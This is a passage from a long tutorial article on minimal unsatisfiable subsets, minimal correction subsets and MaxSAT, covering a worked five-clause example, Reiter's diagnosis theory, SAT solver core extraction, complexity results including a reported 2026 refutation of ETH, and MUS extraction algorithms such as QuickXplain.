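# Minimal correction subsets, MaxSAT and the repair of inconsistent constraint sets

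## What are minimal unsatisfiable subsets, minimal correction subsets and MaxSAT?

A set of constraints is inconsistent when nothing can meet all of them at once. This can happen in software configurations, circuit designs and bodies of stored beliefs. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is an inconsistent group of constraints that would become consistent if any one of them were removed, so it explains what is wrong. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a repair: a group of constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent, and where putting any one of them back would make the rest inconsistent again. There are usually many possible repairs. When each constraint has a weight, maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) is the problem of finding a repair with the lowest total weight.

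As far as anyone knows, these tasks are intractable in the worst case, yet programs solve many large instances from industry. An AI agent with contradictory beliefs or preferences faces a problem of the same form, but the programs may not work as well there as they do on engineering problems.

### Clauses and satisfiability

The usual language for these problems is propositional logic. A variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins literals with "or", so it holds if at least one of its literals is true. A formula here is a set of clauses. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable, and a SAT call is one run of the solver.

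Ordinary rules are usually easy to write as clauses. Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems*, give an example from BusyBox, a compact replacement for many standard Linux utilities with 613 optional features. The feature PIE is available only if the feature STATIC is off. "If PIE, then not STATIC" is false only when both are on, so it is equivalent to the clause (not PIE or not STATIC). Most rules in such systems are about this simple. Across the 2,371 formulas in their study, roughly 98% of clauses have at most two literals. The largest formula, for the Linux kernel, has 527,240 clauses.

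The running example has five such clauses, which *Core-Guided Minimal Correction Set and Core Enumeration*, by Narodytska, Bjørner and colleagues, uses to illustrate the same definitions. The variable x means that the program is on the machine, and y and z each mean that one of two libraries is present. Each clause's weight is the penalty for giving it up.

| Clause | Formula | Reading | Weight |
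|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | x | install the program | 5 |
| C2 | not x or y | the program needs library y | 3 |
| C3 | not y | policy forbids library y | 1 |
| C4 | not x or z | the program needs library z | 3 |
| C5 | not z | policy forbids library z | 2 |

Three variables allow eight assignments, few enough to check by hand.

| x | y | z | Clauses that fail | Their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
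| false | false | false | C1 | 5 |
| false | true | false | C1, C3 | 6 |
| false | false | true | C1, C5 | 7 |
| false | true | true | C1, C3, C5 | 8 |
| true | false | false | C2, C4 | 6 |
| true | false | true | C2, C5 | 5 |
| true | true | false | C3, C4 | 4 |
| true | true | true | C3, C5 | 3 |

Something fails in every row, so the formula is unsatisfiable. (With 50 variables the table would have about a quadrillion rows, which is why nobody solves these problems this way.)

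### Conflicts and repairs

A core is a set of clauses that cannot all hold together. All five clauses form a core, and so do C1 to C4, but both sets contain clauses that can be removed without making the rest satisfiable. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a core that becomes satisfiable when any one clause is removed. {C1, C2, C3} is a MUS. Without C1 the program can be left uninstalled, without C2 it can be installed without its library y, and without C3 the library can be installed too. {C1, C4, C5} is a MUS for the same reasons, with z in place of y. These are the only two MUSes. Every core contains C1, because leaving everything uninstalled satisfies the other four clauses, and every core also contains both C2 and C3 or both C4 and C5, because y and z do not interact.

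A correction set is a set of clauses whose removal leaves a satisfiable formula, and an MCS is a correction set with no smaller correction set inside it. In each row of the table of assignments, the clauses that fail form a correction set, since that row's assignment satisfies all the others. Three of these eight sets are not minimal, because they contain other clauses besides C1 and removing C1 alone is enough. The other five are the MCSes: {C1}, {C2, C4}, {C2, C5}, {C3, C4} and {C3, C5}.

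Removing an MCS leaves a maximal satisfiable subset (MSS), a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if any removed clause is added back. Removing {C3, C5} leaves the MSS {C1, C2, C4}. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) points out that MSSes and MCSes encode the same information, and that the MCS is often the smaller and more useful of the two.

All of this relies on the fact that adding a constraint to an inconsistent set never makes it consistent. Minimality can therefore be tested with few SAT calls. To confirm that a correction set of 20 clauses is minimal, we can put each clause back on its own and check that the contradiction returns. This takes 20 SAT calls, rather than one for each of the million or so subsets.

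A minimal repair also commits whoever makes it to the negation of every clause they removed. Putting any removed clause back would make the remaining MSS inconsistent, so the MSS implies that each removed clause is false. For example, removing the bans C3 and C5 leaves three clauses (install the program, it needs y, it needs z), which together imply that both libraries will be on the machine.

### Weights and hard clauses

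Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one MCS over another. In the example, removing {C1} means giving up on the program, and removing {C3, C5} means lifting both bans. Removing {C2, C4} drops the statements that the program needs its libraries, which restores consistency but presumably leaves a program that crashes. MaxSAT chooses the MCS with the lowest total weight. With the weights above, {C1} has weight 5 and {C3, C5} has weight 1 + 2 = 3, the lowest in the table. MaxSAT therefore removes two clauses, even though removing C1 alone would also restore consistency.

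A minimal correction set is thus not necessarily the smallest one or the one with the lowest total weight. If all weights are equal, solving MaxSAT means finding a correction set with the fewest clauses, here {C1}. When all weights are positive, the clauses removed by an optimal MaxSAT solution form an MCS, because otherwise one of them could be restored and the total weight removed would fall. An MCS need not be optimal, though. With equal weights, {C2, C4} is an MCS with twice the weight of {C1}. A suitable choice of weights can make any given MCS optimal, so whether a MaxSAT solver's answer is sensible depends on the weights it is given. For example, if C2 and C4 have weight 1 and every other clause has weight 10, the optimal solution deletes the dependencies, C2 and C4, for a total weight of 2.

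A hard clause must hold, while a soft clause may be violated with a penalty equal to its weight. *Partial* MaxSAT allows both kinds. *Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) gives the standard definition of *weighted partial* MaxSAT as the problem of satisfying every hard clause while minimising the total weight of the soft clauses that fail. From here on, "MaxSAT" means this weighted partial version. Cores, MUSes and MCSes then contain only soft clauses, and the hard clauses are always assumed to be present.

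The five clauses of the example are all soft. If we make the two dependencies, C2 and C4, hard, the MUSes shrink to {C1, C3} and {C1, C5}, because the dependencies can no longer be members. Only two MCSes remain, {C1} and {C3, C5}, because a repair can no longer violate the program's requirements. If the hard clauses contradict one another, no repair exists, whatever the weights.

### The duality between conflicts and repairs

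The example has two conflicts and five repairs, and either list determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if no proper subset of it also does so. Provided the hard clauses are consistent on their own:

- the MCSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes;
- the MUSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes.

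Take any set R of soft clauses. If R contains no clause from some MUS, removing R leaves that MUS intact, so the remaining clauses are still inconsistent. If R contains at least one clause from every MUS, the remaining clauses contain no MUS. They must then be consistent, because any inconsistent set can be reduced to a MUS by removing clauses that aren't needed for the inconsistency. The correction sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the MUSes, and the minimal correction sets, the MCSes, are the minimal hitting sets.

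For the other direction, if a set U of soft clauses shares no clause with some MCS, then U lies inside the corresponding MSS, so it is consistent and is not a core. If U is not a core, we can add soft clauses to it one by one until no other can be added without making it inconsistent. The result is an MSS, and its complement is an MCS that shares no clause with U. So the cores are exactly the hitting sets of the MCSes, and the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets.

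In the example, a set that hits both {C1, C2, C3} and {C1, C4, C5} must contain either C1 or one clause from each of {C2, C3} and {C4, C5}. This gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 minimal hitting sets, which are the five MCSes. Conversely, a set that hits all five MCSes must contain C1, because {C1} is one of them. If it lacks C2, it must also contain both C4 and C5 to hit {C2, C4} and {C2, C5}, and the same is true if it lacks C3. So it contains C1 and either both C2 and C3 or both C4 and C5, and the minimal such sets are the two MUSes.

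*Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (Belov and Marques-Silva, 2012) extends the theorem to groups of clauses that are kept or removed together. The proof uses the fact that each member of a minimal hitting set is the only member that hits some particular set, since otherwise it could be dropped. In {C3, C5}, only C3 hits the conflict over y, and only C5 hits the conflict over z. Each clause removed in a minimal repair is therefore needed to resolve a specific conflict.

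Liffiton and colleagues stress that, because of the duality, once one list is complete, a program can compute the other from the clause numbers alone, without looking at the constraints again.

### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

Belov and Marques-Silva note that researchers have proved this theorem several times, and the earliest version they know of is about faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, wanted to find broken components from a description of how a system should work and an observation that it doesn't, without records of past failures. His system description contains statements such as "if this gate is not abnormal, its output is the *and* of its inputs". Under this description, the assumption that every component is normal contradicts the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that dropping the assumption of normality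 only for them restores consistency. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the observation.

In model-based diagnosis, the system description and the observation are hard clauses, and "component c is normal" is a soft clause for each component c. Diagnoses are MCSes, and minimal conflict sets are MUSes. Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025) write the problem as partial MaxSAT in this way in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*.

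Reiter's worked example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits. It has two exclusive-or gates X1 and X2, two and-gates A1 and A2, and an or-gate O1. The inputs are 1, 0 and 1, so the sum bit should be 0 and the carry bit 1, but the circuit outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. If X1 and X2 both work, X1 passes a 1 to X2, and X2 outputs 0. X2 actually outputs 1, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 all work, A2 receives two 1s and sends a 1 to O1, which outputs 1 whatever A1 does. O1 actually outputs 0, so {X1, A2, O1} is also a conflict set. The three diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of these two conflict sets, namely {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

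Reiter proved that diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, whether one uses all conflict sets or only the minimal ones. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams independently reached the same characterisation. Reiter's only criticism of their version was that it relied on sound intuitions without formal definitions.

He also turned the theorem into a search procedure that doesn't need the full list of conflicts in advance. The procedure builds a tree. At the root, a theorem prover returns any one conflict set, say {X1, X2}, and the tree gets a branch for each member. On the X1 branch, the prover finds no conflict among the remaining components, so {X1} is a diagnosis. On the X2 branch, it returns {X1, A2, O1}, which adds three more branches. The one for X1 is closed because {X2, X1} contains a known diagnosis, and the other two end in the diagnoses {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The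 search takes five calls to the prover.

In a later correction, Russell Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that the published procedure can miss diagnoses, and they supplied a revised version with a proof. The error did not affect the theorem.

### How a solver finds a core

Reiter allowed any prover that returns a conflict when one exists. For clauses, the provers now used are SAT solvers based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), a method from the mid-1990s. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes the method in detail.

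The solver relies mainly on unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true, and setting it may force a literal in another clause. When no more literals can be forced, the solver picks an unassigned variable, guesses its value (a decision) and propagates again. This continues until every variable has a value, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or until all literals of some clause are false, which is a conflict.

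The solver then works out why. Three clauses from an example by Marques-Silva and colleagues, with the letters changed, are (not p or not q), (a or not p or not r) and (q or r). Suppose the solver set a to false early on and, several decisions later, p became true. Propagation makes q and r false, so (q or r) fails. Combining (q or r) with (not p or not q) cancels q and gives (not p or r). Combining that with (a or not p or not r) cancels r and gives the learned clause, (a or not p). It follows from the existing clauses, so adding it loses no solutions. The solver jumps back to the point where it set a to false, and the learned clause now forces p to be false. Propagation on the three original clauses alone would not have forced any variable at that point. *Dsat* (2026) calls such clauses "empowering" for this reason. A conflict that depends on no decision proves the formula unsatisfiable.

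To get a core out of this, programmers add a fresh selector variable to each soft clause, so C1 becomes (not s1 or x), C2 becomes (not s2 or not x or y), and so on. Setting a selector to true turns its clause on, and setting it to false makes the clause hold trivially. The same device reduces every soft clause to a single literal. *Redundancy rules for MaxSAT* (2025) notes that replacing a soft clause C with the hard clause (C or b) and the soft clause (not b) does not affect the cost. The variable b is a selector with the sign reversed.

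The user then asks for a solution under the assumption that certain selectors are true. MiniSat, described in Eén and Sörensson's *An Extensible SAT-solver*, accepts such a list of temporary assumptions and withdraws them after each call. The clauses it has learned remain valid for later calls because they follow from the formula alone. To return a core as well, a modern solver needs two simple changes, according to *A Single-Instance Incremental SAT Formulation of Proof- and Counterexample-Based Abstraction* (Een, Mishchenko and Amla, 2010). It must make its first decisions on the assumptions, and when a conflict contradicts them, it must trace the reasons back to the assumptions responsible.

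In the running example, suppose the solver assumes s1 to s5 in order. s1 makes x true, and s2 then makes y true. Now (not s3 or not y) forces s3 to be false, which contradicts the assumption that it is true. The solver traces this back: s3 is false because of y, y is true because of s2 and x, and x is true because of s1. The final clause is therefore (not s1 or not s2 or not s3), which gives the core {C1, C2, C3}. The solver stops before reaching s4 and s5. If the assumptions had come in the opposite order, it would have found {C1, C4, C5}.

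A SAT call under assumptions therefore returns a core if it fails. If it succeeds, it returns an assignment, and the soft clauses that the assignment violates form a correction set. Neither the core nor the correction set is necessarily minimal. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2014) gives a nine-clause instance for which the solver Yices returns a core containing a redundant clause. In the running example, if only C2 and C4 are switched on, a solver may return the assignment with x false and both y and z true. That assignment violates C1, C3 and C5, although giving up C1 alone would have been enough.

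## How hard are these problems in the worst case?

As far as anyone knows, a single SAT call can take exponential time on the worst inputs, and most tasks in this field need more than one call. Complexity theory ranks these tasks by how many calls they need and how those calls depend on one another.

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Unsatisfiability belongs to coNP, the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. No short certificate is known for unsatisfiable formulas in general, and the proofs that solvers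 produce can be exponentially long.

### Recognising a conflict or a repair

To confirm that a set S of soft clauses is an MCS, a program must check that the other clauses are satisfiable and that S is minimal. It can check minimality with a single SAT call instead of putting the clauses of S back one at a time. The program joins the clauses of S with "or" into one long clause, which holds whenever at least one of them does. If this long clause contradicts the rest of the formula, S is minimal. For {C3, C5} in the running example, the long clause is (not y or not z), which contradicts C1, C2 and C4.

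Recognising an MCS therefore requires checking that one formula is satisfiable and another is unsatisfiable. Problems of this form make up the class $D^P$. *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* (2018) credits Chen and Toda (1995) with proving that recognising an MCS is $D^P$-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Christos Papadimitriou and David Wolfe proved in 1988 that recognising a MUS, which also requires one check of each kind, is $D^P$-complete as well.

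With hard clauses, one short construction proves the hardness of both tasks. Take two formulas A and B with no variables in common, and suppose we want to know whether A is satisfiable and B is not, which is the standard $D^P$-complete problem. Add a fresh variable s, and attach (not s) to every clause of B, so that B has force only when s is true. Make all of these clauses hard, and let s be the only soft clause. If s is false, only A matters. If s is true, A and B must both hold. So {s} is a MUS exactly when A is satisfiable and B is not, and {s} is an MCS under exactly the same condition. Checking a repair can thus be this hard even when the repair consists of one clause. (Papadimitriou and Wolfe allowed no hard clauses, so every clause of their formula had to be essential to the conflict, and their construction is longer.)

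### Finding a repair, and finding the best one

Finding one MCS takes at most one SAT call per soft clause, after an initial call to check that the hard clauses are consistent. The basic linear search in *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* goes through the soft clauses in any order, keeps each one that is consistent with those kept so far, and puts the others in the repair. It never needs to reconsider a rejected clause, because keeping more clauses cannot remove a contradiction. On the running example, the order C1 to C5 gives {C3, C5}, and the reverse order gives {C1}.

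MaxSAT requires a repair of minimum total weight, which a program can find by binary search. It checks whether some repair weighs at most half the maximum, then repeats the check on the remaining half of the range. With 1,000 soft clauses of equal weight, this takes about ten calls, far fewer than the linear search may need. A minimum-weight repair is also minimal, so the binary search finds an MCS too. But each call can be much harder, because it adds a constraint on the total weight that links otherwise unrelated soft clauses, whereas the linear search tests only subsets of the original clauses.

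Unequal weights raise the number of calls. If the 1,000 weights can be as large as $2^{1000}$, the halving takes about 1,010 calls. That is still polynomial in the size of the input, because each weight can take about 1,000 binary digits to write down. Mark Krentel proved in 1988 that weighted MaxSAT is complete for $FP^{NP}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with polynomially many SAT calls. He also showed that, unless P = NP, the logarithmic number of calls used for equal weights is not always enough for unequal ones.

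Finding a smallest MUS is harder than finding a smallest MCS. To show that a repair with at most k clauses exists, it is enough to list the clauses and give an assignment that satisfies all the others. To show that a conflict with at most k clauses exists, one must also show that every assignment violates at least one of the listed clauses, and no short certificate for that is available in general. The smallest-MUS question therefore puts a "for every" (assignment) inside a "there is" (set of clauses). Questions of this form make up $\Sigma_2^P$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the smallest-MUS question is complete for that class.

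Someone with no reason to prefer one repair over another may want to know what holds under all of them. In the running example, none of the five original clauses survives every repair, but two other statements hold under all of them: if library y is on the machine, so is the program, and the same is true for library z. *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* mentions such cautious reasoning as one reason to list all MCSes.

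Cautious reasoning, which means deciding whether a statement holds under every repair, is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, the complement of $\Sigma_2^P$. A counterexample is a repair that leaves the statement open or false, but the repair must be minimal, and minimality is a claim about every assignment. The problem is easier if only repairs with the lowest total weight count. A program can find that weight by binary search, then use one more SAT call to look for an assignment that achieves it and violates the statement. With well-chosen weights, cautious reasoning therefore moves from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to a polynomial number of SAT calls.

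### How many conflicts and repairs there can be

The complexity classes above don't measure how many answers there can be. Take three soft clauses (a), (not a or b) and (not b). Together they form one MUS, and removing any one of them is a repair. A formula made of k such triples, each with its own variables, has k MUSes. An MCS contains exactly one clause from each triple, so there are $3^k$ MCSes. For k = 20, the formula has 60 clauses, 20 MUSes and 3,486,784,401 MCSes. A program that printed a million MCSes per second would list them all in just under an hour, but for k = 40 it would need about 385,000 years.

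Finding a minimum-weight repair of this formula is nevertheless trivial, because the triples do not interact and the repair consists of the lowest-weight clause from each. A formula can therefore have very many repairs and still be easy to repair, though the weights are needed to choose among them because logic alone does not.

The two counts can also be reversed, because MUSes and MCSes are each other's minimal hitting sets. Suppose the hard clauses require a parcel to travel by at least one of 20 routes. Each route has three bridges of its own, and the hard clauses also require all three to be in service if the parcel uses that route. For each of the 60 bridges, a soft clause states that the bridge is out of service. A minimal conflict needs one bridge out of service on every route, so there are $3^{20}$ MUSes with 20 soft clauses each. A minimal repair puts all three bridges on one route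 back in service, so there are only 20 MCSes.

Combining the two formulas into one, with no shared variables, makes both lists long, so computing the shorter list and deriving the other from it no longer helps. The MUS counts add, because each conflict lies within one of the two parts, giving about 3.5 billion again. The MCS counts multiply, because a repair must fix both parts, giving about 70 billion.

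The numbers of MUSes and MCSes can also be equal. *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* gives an example with six clauses over two variables that has four MUSes of two to four clauses each and four MCSes of two clauses each. It also reports that the number of MCSes is exponential in the worst case but stays low in many practical situations.

### Classes of formulas where repair is easier

A Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation. "If p and q, then r" has this form, and so do all five clauses of the running example. Testing a set of Horn clauses for satisfiability takes linear time and no guessing. The test starts with every variable false and makes a variable true only when some clause forces it. If a clause is still false when nothing more is forced, the set is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, the resulting assignment satisfies every clause.

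Since the SAT call was the expensive step, most of the tasks become easier once it is cheap.

| Task | Class in general | Class with Horn clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a MUS or an MCS | $D^P$-complete | P |
| Find one MCS | polynomial time with at most one SAT call per soft clause | polynomial time |
| Find a cheapest repair (MaxSAT) | $FP^{NP}$-complete | still NP-hard |
| Decide whether a MUS with at most k clauses exists | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | NP |
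| Decide whether a statement holds under every repair | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP |

MaxSAT is the exception, because its difficulty lies in choosing which clauses to give up. One example is choosing a team from a group in which certain pairs refuse to work together. Each person p has a soft clause (p), which is satisfied if p is on the team, and each bad pair p, q has a hard clause (not p or not q), which keeps the two apart. The smallest repair gives the largest possible team, and finding it is a classic NP-hard problem (maximum independent set). Every clause here is Horn and has at most two literals. The same is true of the formula with $3^k$ repairs, so restricting the clauses does not shorten the list of repairs either.

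Formulas in which every clause has at most two literals also allow a linear-time satisfiability test. A clause (x or y) amounts to two implications, from (not x) to y and from (not y) to x, which a program can represent as arrows between literals. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, a path of arrows leads from x to (not x) and another leads back. In the conflict {C1, C2, C3}, for example, a fact (x) starts a chain of implications (here just one, from x to y), and a second fact (not y) contradicts the end of the chain.

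Kullmann and Clewer (2026), in *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs*, give a linear-time test for whether a set of clauses with at most two literals each is a MUS. The obvious method, which removes each clause in turn and tests the rest, takes quadratic time. They also show how to find, in quadratic time, a MUS that contains at least one single-literal clause, if such a MUS exists. It can contain at most two single-literal clauses.

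Other questions about two-literal clauses remain hard or open. The deficiency of a MUS, one measure of its simplicity, is its number of clauses minus its number of variables, and is always at least one. Deciding whether a two-literal formula contains a MUS of deficiency one is NP-complete. Kullmann and Clewer refine this result by showing which kinds of MUS make the problem hard. They also note that a known algorithm lists all MUSes for Horn clauses with at most polynomial time between one and the next, but they call the complexity of this task for two-literal clauses "wide open".

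Repair by deletion becomes manageable when few deletions suffice. If every conflict has at most d soft clauses and k deletions are enough, Reiter's search tree branches at most d ways at each of k levels, so it has at most $d^k$ leaves at that depth. In the team problem, d is 2. In other two-literal formulas, a conflict may be a very long chain, which makes this bound useless. Igor Razgon and Barry O'Sullivan nevertheless proved in 2008 that two-literal formulas can be repaired in time at most $15^k$ times a polynomial in the size of the formula, and later work brought the base below 3. This is possible because breaking the contradictions amounts to cutting paths in the diagram of arrows, and an algorithm can search for small cuts however long the paths are. For ten deletions among 10,000 clauses, the factor $3^{10}$ is 59,049, whereas there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten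 clauses.

Cambelo and colleagues found that 98% of the clauses in software configurations have at most two literals, but that share does not by itself guarantee that a formula is easy. Adding enough jointly satisfiable two-literal clauses over new variables to a hard formula of three-literal clauses raises the share to 98% and leaves the formula as hard as before.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

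All claims that these tasks are intractable rest on conjectures. The best known is that P differs from NP, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability exists. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses with at most three literals, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) uses as an example a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that solves 3-SAT with n variables in time proportional to about $1.618^n$. For 100 variables that is roughly $8 \times 10^{20}$ steps, compared with $10^{30}$ for trying every assignment, but the growth is still exponential.

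ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is the hypothesis that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$ (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Under a strong version, SETH, the best possible running time approaches $2^n$, the time exhaustive search takes, as clauses get longer.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted ETH, and SETH fell with it. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed maximum length, and it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. With n variables and m clauses it takes time

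$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every positive c, which ETH ruled out. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler human-written proofs soon followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They used ChatGPT extensively, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

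Many lower bounds for other problems depended on ETH, and Fortnow lists several. ETH implies that finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes time exponential in n. SETH implies that finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list can't be done substantially faster than by comparing all pairs. These bounds have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

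With the new algorithm, the linear search for an MCS takes subexponential time if the original clauses have bounded length, because it tests only subsets of those clauses and each test takes subexponential time. MaxSAT is less straightforward because the constraint on the total weight needs extra variables. With equal weights, a constant number of extra variables per soft clause is enough, so a repair that removes the fewest soft clauses can also be found in subexponential time, as long as the soft clauses do not greatly outnumber the variables.

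The result does not extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It also leaves P versus NP open, because a running time can be less than exponential and still far more than polynomial. If P = NP, every task in the table of classes would have a polynomial-time algorithm, including those on the second level of the hierarchy, but listing all the repairs of the 20 triples would still mean printing 3,486,784,401 sets.

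In practice, the new algorithm's advantage over exhaustive search grows very slowly with the number of variables. If we set the hidden constant in the exponent to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which means no saving, and falls to one half only at $2^{256}$ variables, a number with 78 digits.

The actual thresholds are far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated them from the parameter choices in OpenAI's paper, using exact integer arithmetic. The version of the algorithm that achieves the stated running time does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the paper's main text, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The Linux kernel formula has about $2^{19}$ clauses. Szeider concludes that the algorithm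 tries every assignment on any input that fits into a computer's memory.

An asymptotic bound describes growth as n goes to infinity, so an algorithm can lower it even if it does better only on formulas too large to write down. That happened here, and no real instance became easier. Someone might still find a variant with a much lower threshold, since Szeider's calculation covers only the algorithm that OpenAI published. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat CDCL, the method that SAT solvers already use, though he gives no argument for "never".

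## How is a single conflict or a single repair extracted?

Finding one MUS or one MCS takes at most about one SAT call per soft clause, however many of either the formula has. A large formula can still require many calls, and much of the progress since the 1990s has come from making fewer of them. Below, m is the number of soft clauses, and every call includes any hard clauses.

### Finding a conflict by deletion

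The standard way to find a MUS, which dates from the early 1990s, is to start with all the soft clauses and try removing each one in turn.

```
M := all soft clauses
for each clause c in M:
    if M without c is unsatisfiable:     (one SAT call)
        remove c from M
return M
```

On the running example, testing C1 to C5 in order takes five calls and returns {C1, C4, C5}.

| Clause tested | Other clauses still in M | Result of the call | Decision |
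|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | C2, C3, C4, C5 | satisfiable | keep C1 |
| C2 | C1, C3, C4, C5 | unsatisfiable | remove C2 |
| C3 | C1, C4, C5 | unsatisfiable | remove C3 |
| C4 | C1, C5 | satisfiable | keep C4 |
| C5 | C1, C4 | satisfiable | keep C5 |

One pass over the clauses is enough because the procedure keeps a clause only if the rest of M is satisfiable without it, and M only shrinks after that, so the rest stays satisfiable. A clause is necessary to an inconsistent set if removing it makes the set consistent (the usual term is "transition clause"). A necessary clause belongs to every MUS inside the set. C1 is necessary from the start, but C4 becomes necessary only after the procedure removes C2, which eliminates the conflict over library y.

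The order of testing determines which MUS the procedure returns. It removes a clause whenever the remaining ones still contain a conflict, so clauses tested late are more likely to survive. Testing C5 first and C1 last returns {C1, C2, C3} instead. Testing unfamiliar constraints first therefore makes the explanation more likely to consist of familiar ones.

### Insertion and QuickXplain

Deletion makes m calls even when the conflict is small. If 10,000 soft clauses contain a single conflict of ten clauses, 9,990 of the calls only remove irrelevant clauses.

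Insertion instead starts with an empty set and adds clauses until the set becomes inconsistent. The last clause added is necessary for that inconsistency, so it goes into the MUS, and the clauses not yet added can be discarded. The procedure then restarts from the clauses already in the MUS, and repeats until those clauses are inconsistent by themselves. In the running example, the first round adds C1, C2 and C3, finds a contradiction, puts C3 in the MUS and discards C4 and C5. The next two rounds find C2 and C1. Each round finds one clause of the MUS and can take up to m calls, so the total can reach roughly m × k, where k is the size of the largest MUS. With 10,000 clauses and a ten-clause MUS, that is about 100,000 calls.

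Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain (2004) discards clauses in blocks. It splits the soft clauses into two halves and finds which clauses of the second half a conflict needs if the whole first half is kept. If the first half is inconsistent by itself, the conflict needs none of them, and one solver call has removed half the soft clauses. Otherwise, QuickXplain splits the second half and repeats the procedure. It then keeps only the needed clauses of the second half and finds which clauses of the first half must accompany them.

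In the running example, the halves are {C1, C2} and {C3, C4, C5}.

1. {C1, C2} is consistent, so the second half must contribute something. QuickXplain splits it into {C3} and {C4, C5}.
2. {C1, C2, C3} is inconsistent, so C4 and C5 go together. C3 must be needed, because C1 and C2 were consistent without it.
3. {C3} is consistent, so the first half must contribute something too.
4. {C1, C3} is consistent, so C2 is needed.
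5. {C2, C3} is consistent, so C1 is needed.

The result is {C1, C2, C3} after five calls, which saves nothing on a formula this small. On larger ones the saving can be great. Junker's bound is

$$2k\log_2(m/k) + 2k$$

calls. For 10,000 clauses and a conflict of ten, this comes to about 220. But the bound falls below the m calls of deletion only if the conflict contains less than an eighth of the clauses. If every clause belongs to the conflict, QuickXplain needs about twice as many calls as deletion.

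QuickXplain's recursion is only a few lines long, but people find it hard to follow. In *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, Rodler (2020) reports that both students and experienced professors usually have to write out an example before they see why it works. The paper also gives the first published proof of Junker's own formulation, sixteen years after the algorithm appeared, although Aaron Bradley and Zohar Manna had already proved the correctness of a procedure they described as equivalent. Rodler cites the mistake in Reiter's search tree as a reason for wanting a proof. Outside constraint solving, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) adapts QuickXplain to find small sets of input features that explain a result, and reports that it tends to give smaller explanations than a binary-search method but takes longer.

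### Cores and model rotation

Plain deletion uses only the yes-or-no answer from each SAT call. The solver also returns a core if the formula is unsatisfiable and an assignment if it is satisfiable, and the two most important accelerations use this extra output.

The first technique, clause-set refinement, applies when a call fails. The core is inconsistent, so it contains a MUS, and every clause outside it can be removed at once. This never removes a clause already marked as necessary, because the remaining clauses would be consistent without it. In the running example, the second call tests C1, C3, C4 and C5, and the solver returns the core {C1, C4, C5}. This removes C3 along with C2 and saves a call. Extractors often apply the same idea before they start, by passing each core back to the solver a few times to see if it shrinks, which is called trimming.

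Model rotation finds more necessary clauses without further SAT calls by reusing the satisfying assignments, or models, that the solver has already returned. If M without c is satisfiable, the solver's assignment satisfies every clause in M except c, since M as a whole is inconsistent. Changing the value of one variable in c makes c true, because all its literals were false, but at least one other clause in M must then fail. If exactly one clause c′ fails, the new assignment satisfies all of M except c′. This makes c′ necessary by definition, so it belongs in the MUS. The procedure can then rotate again from c′.

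Here is the earlier trace with both accelerations switched on.

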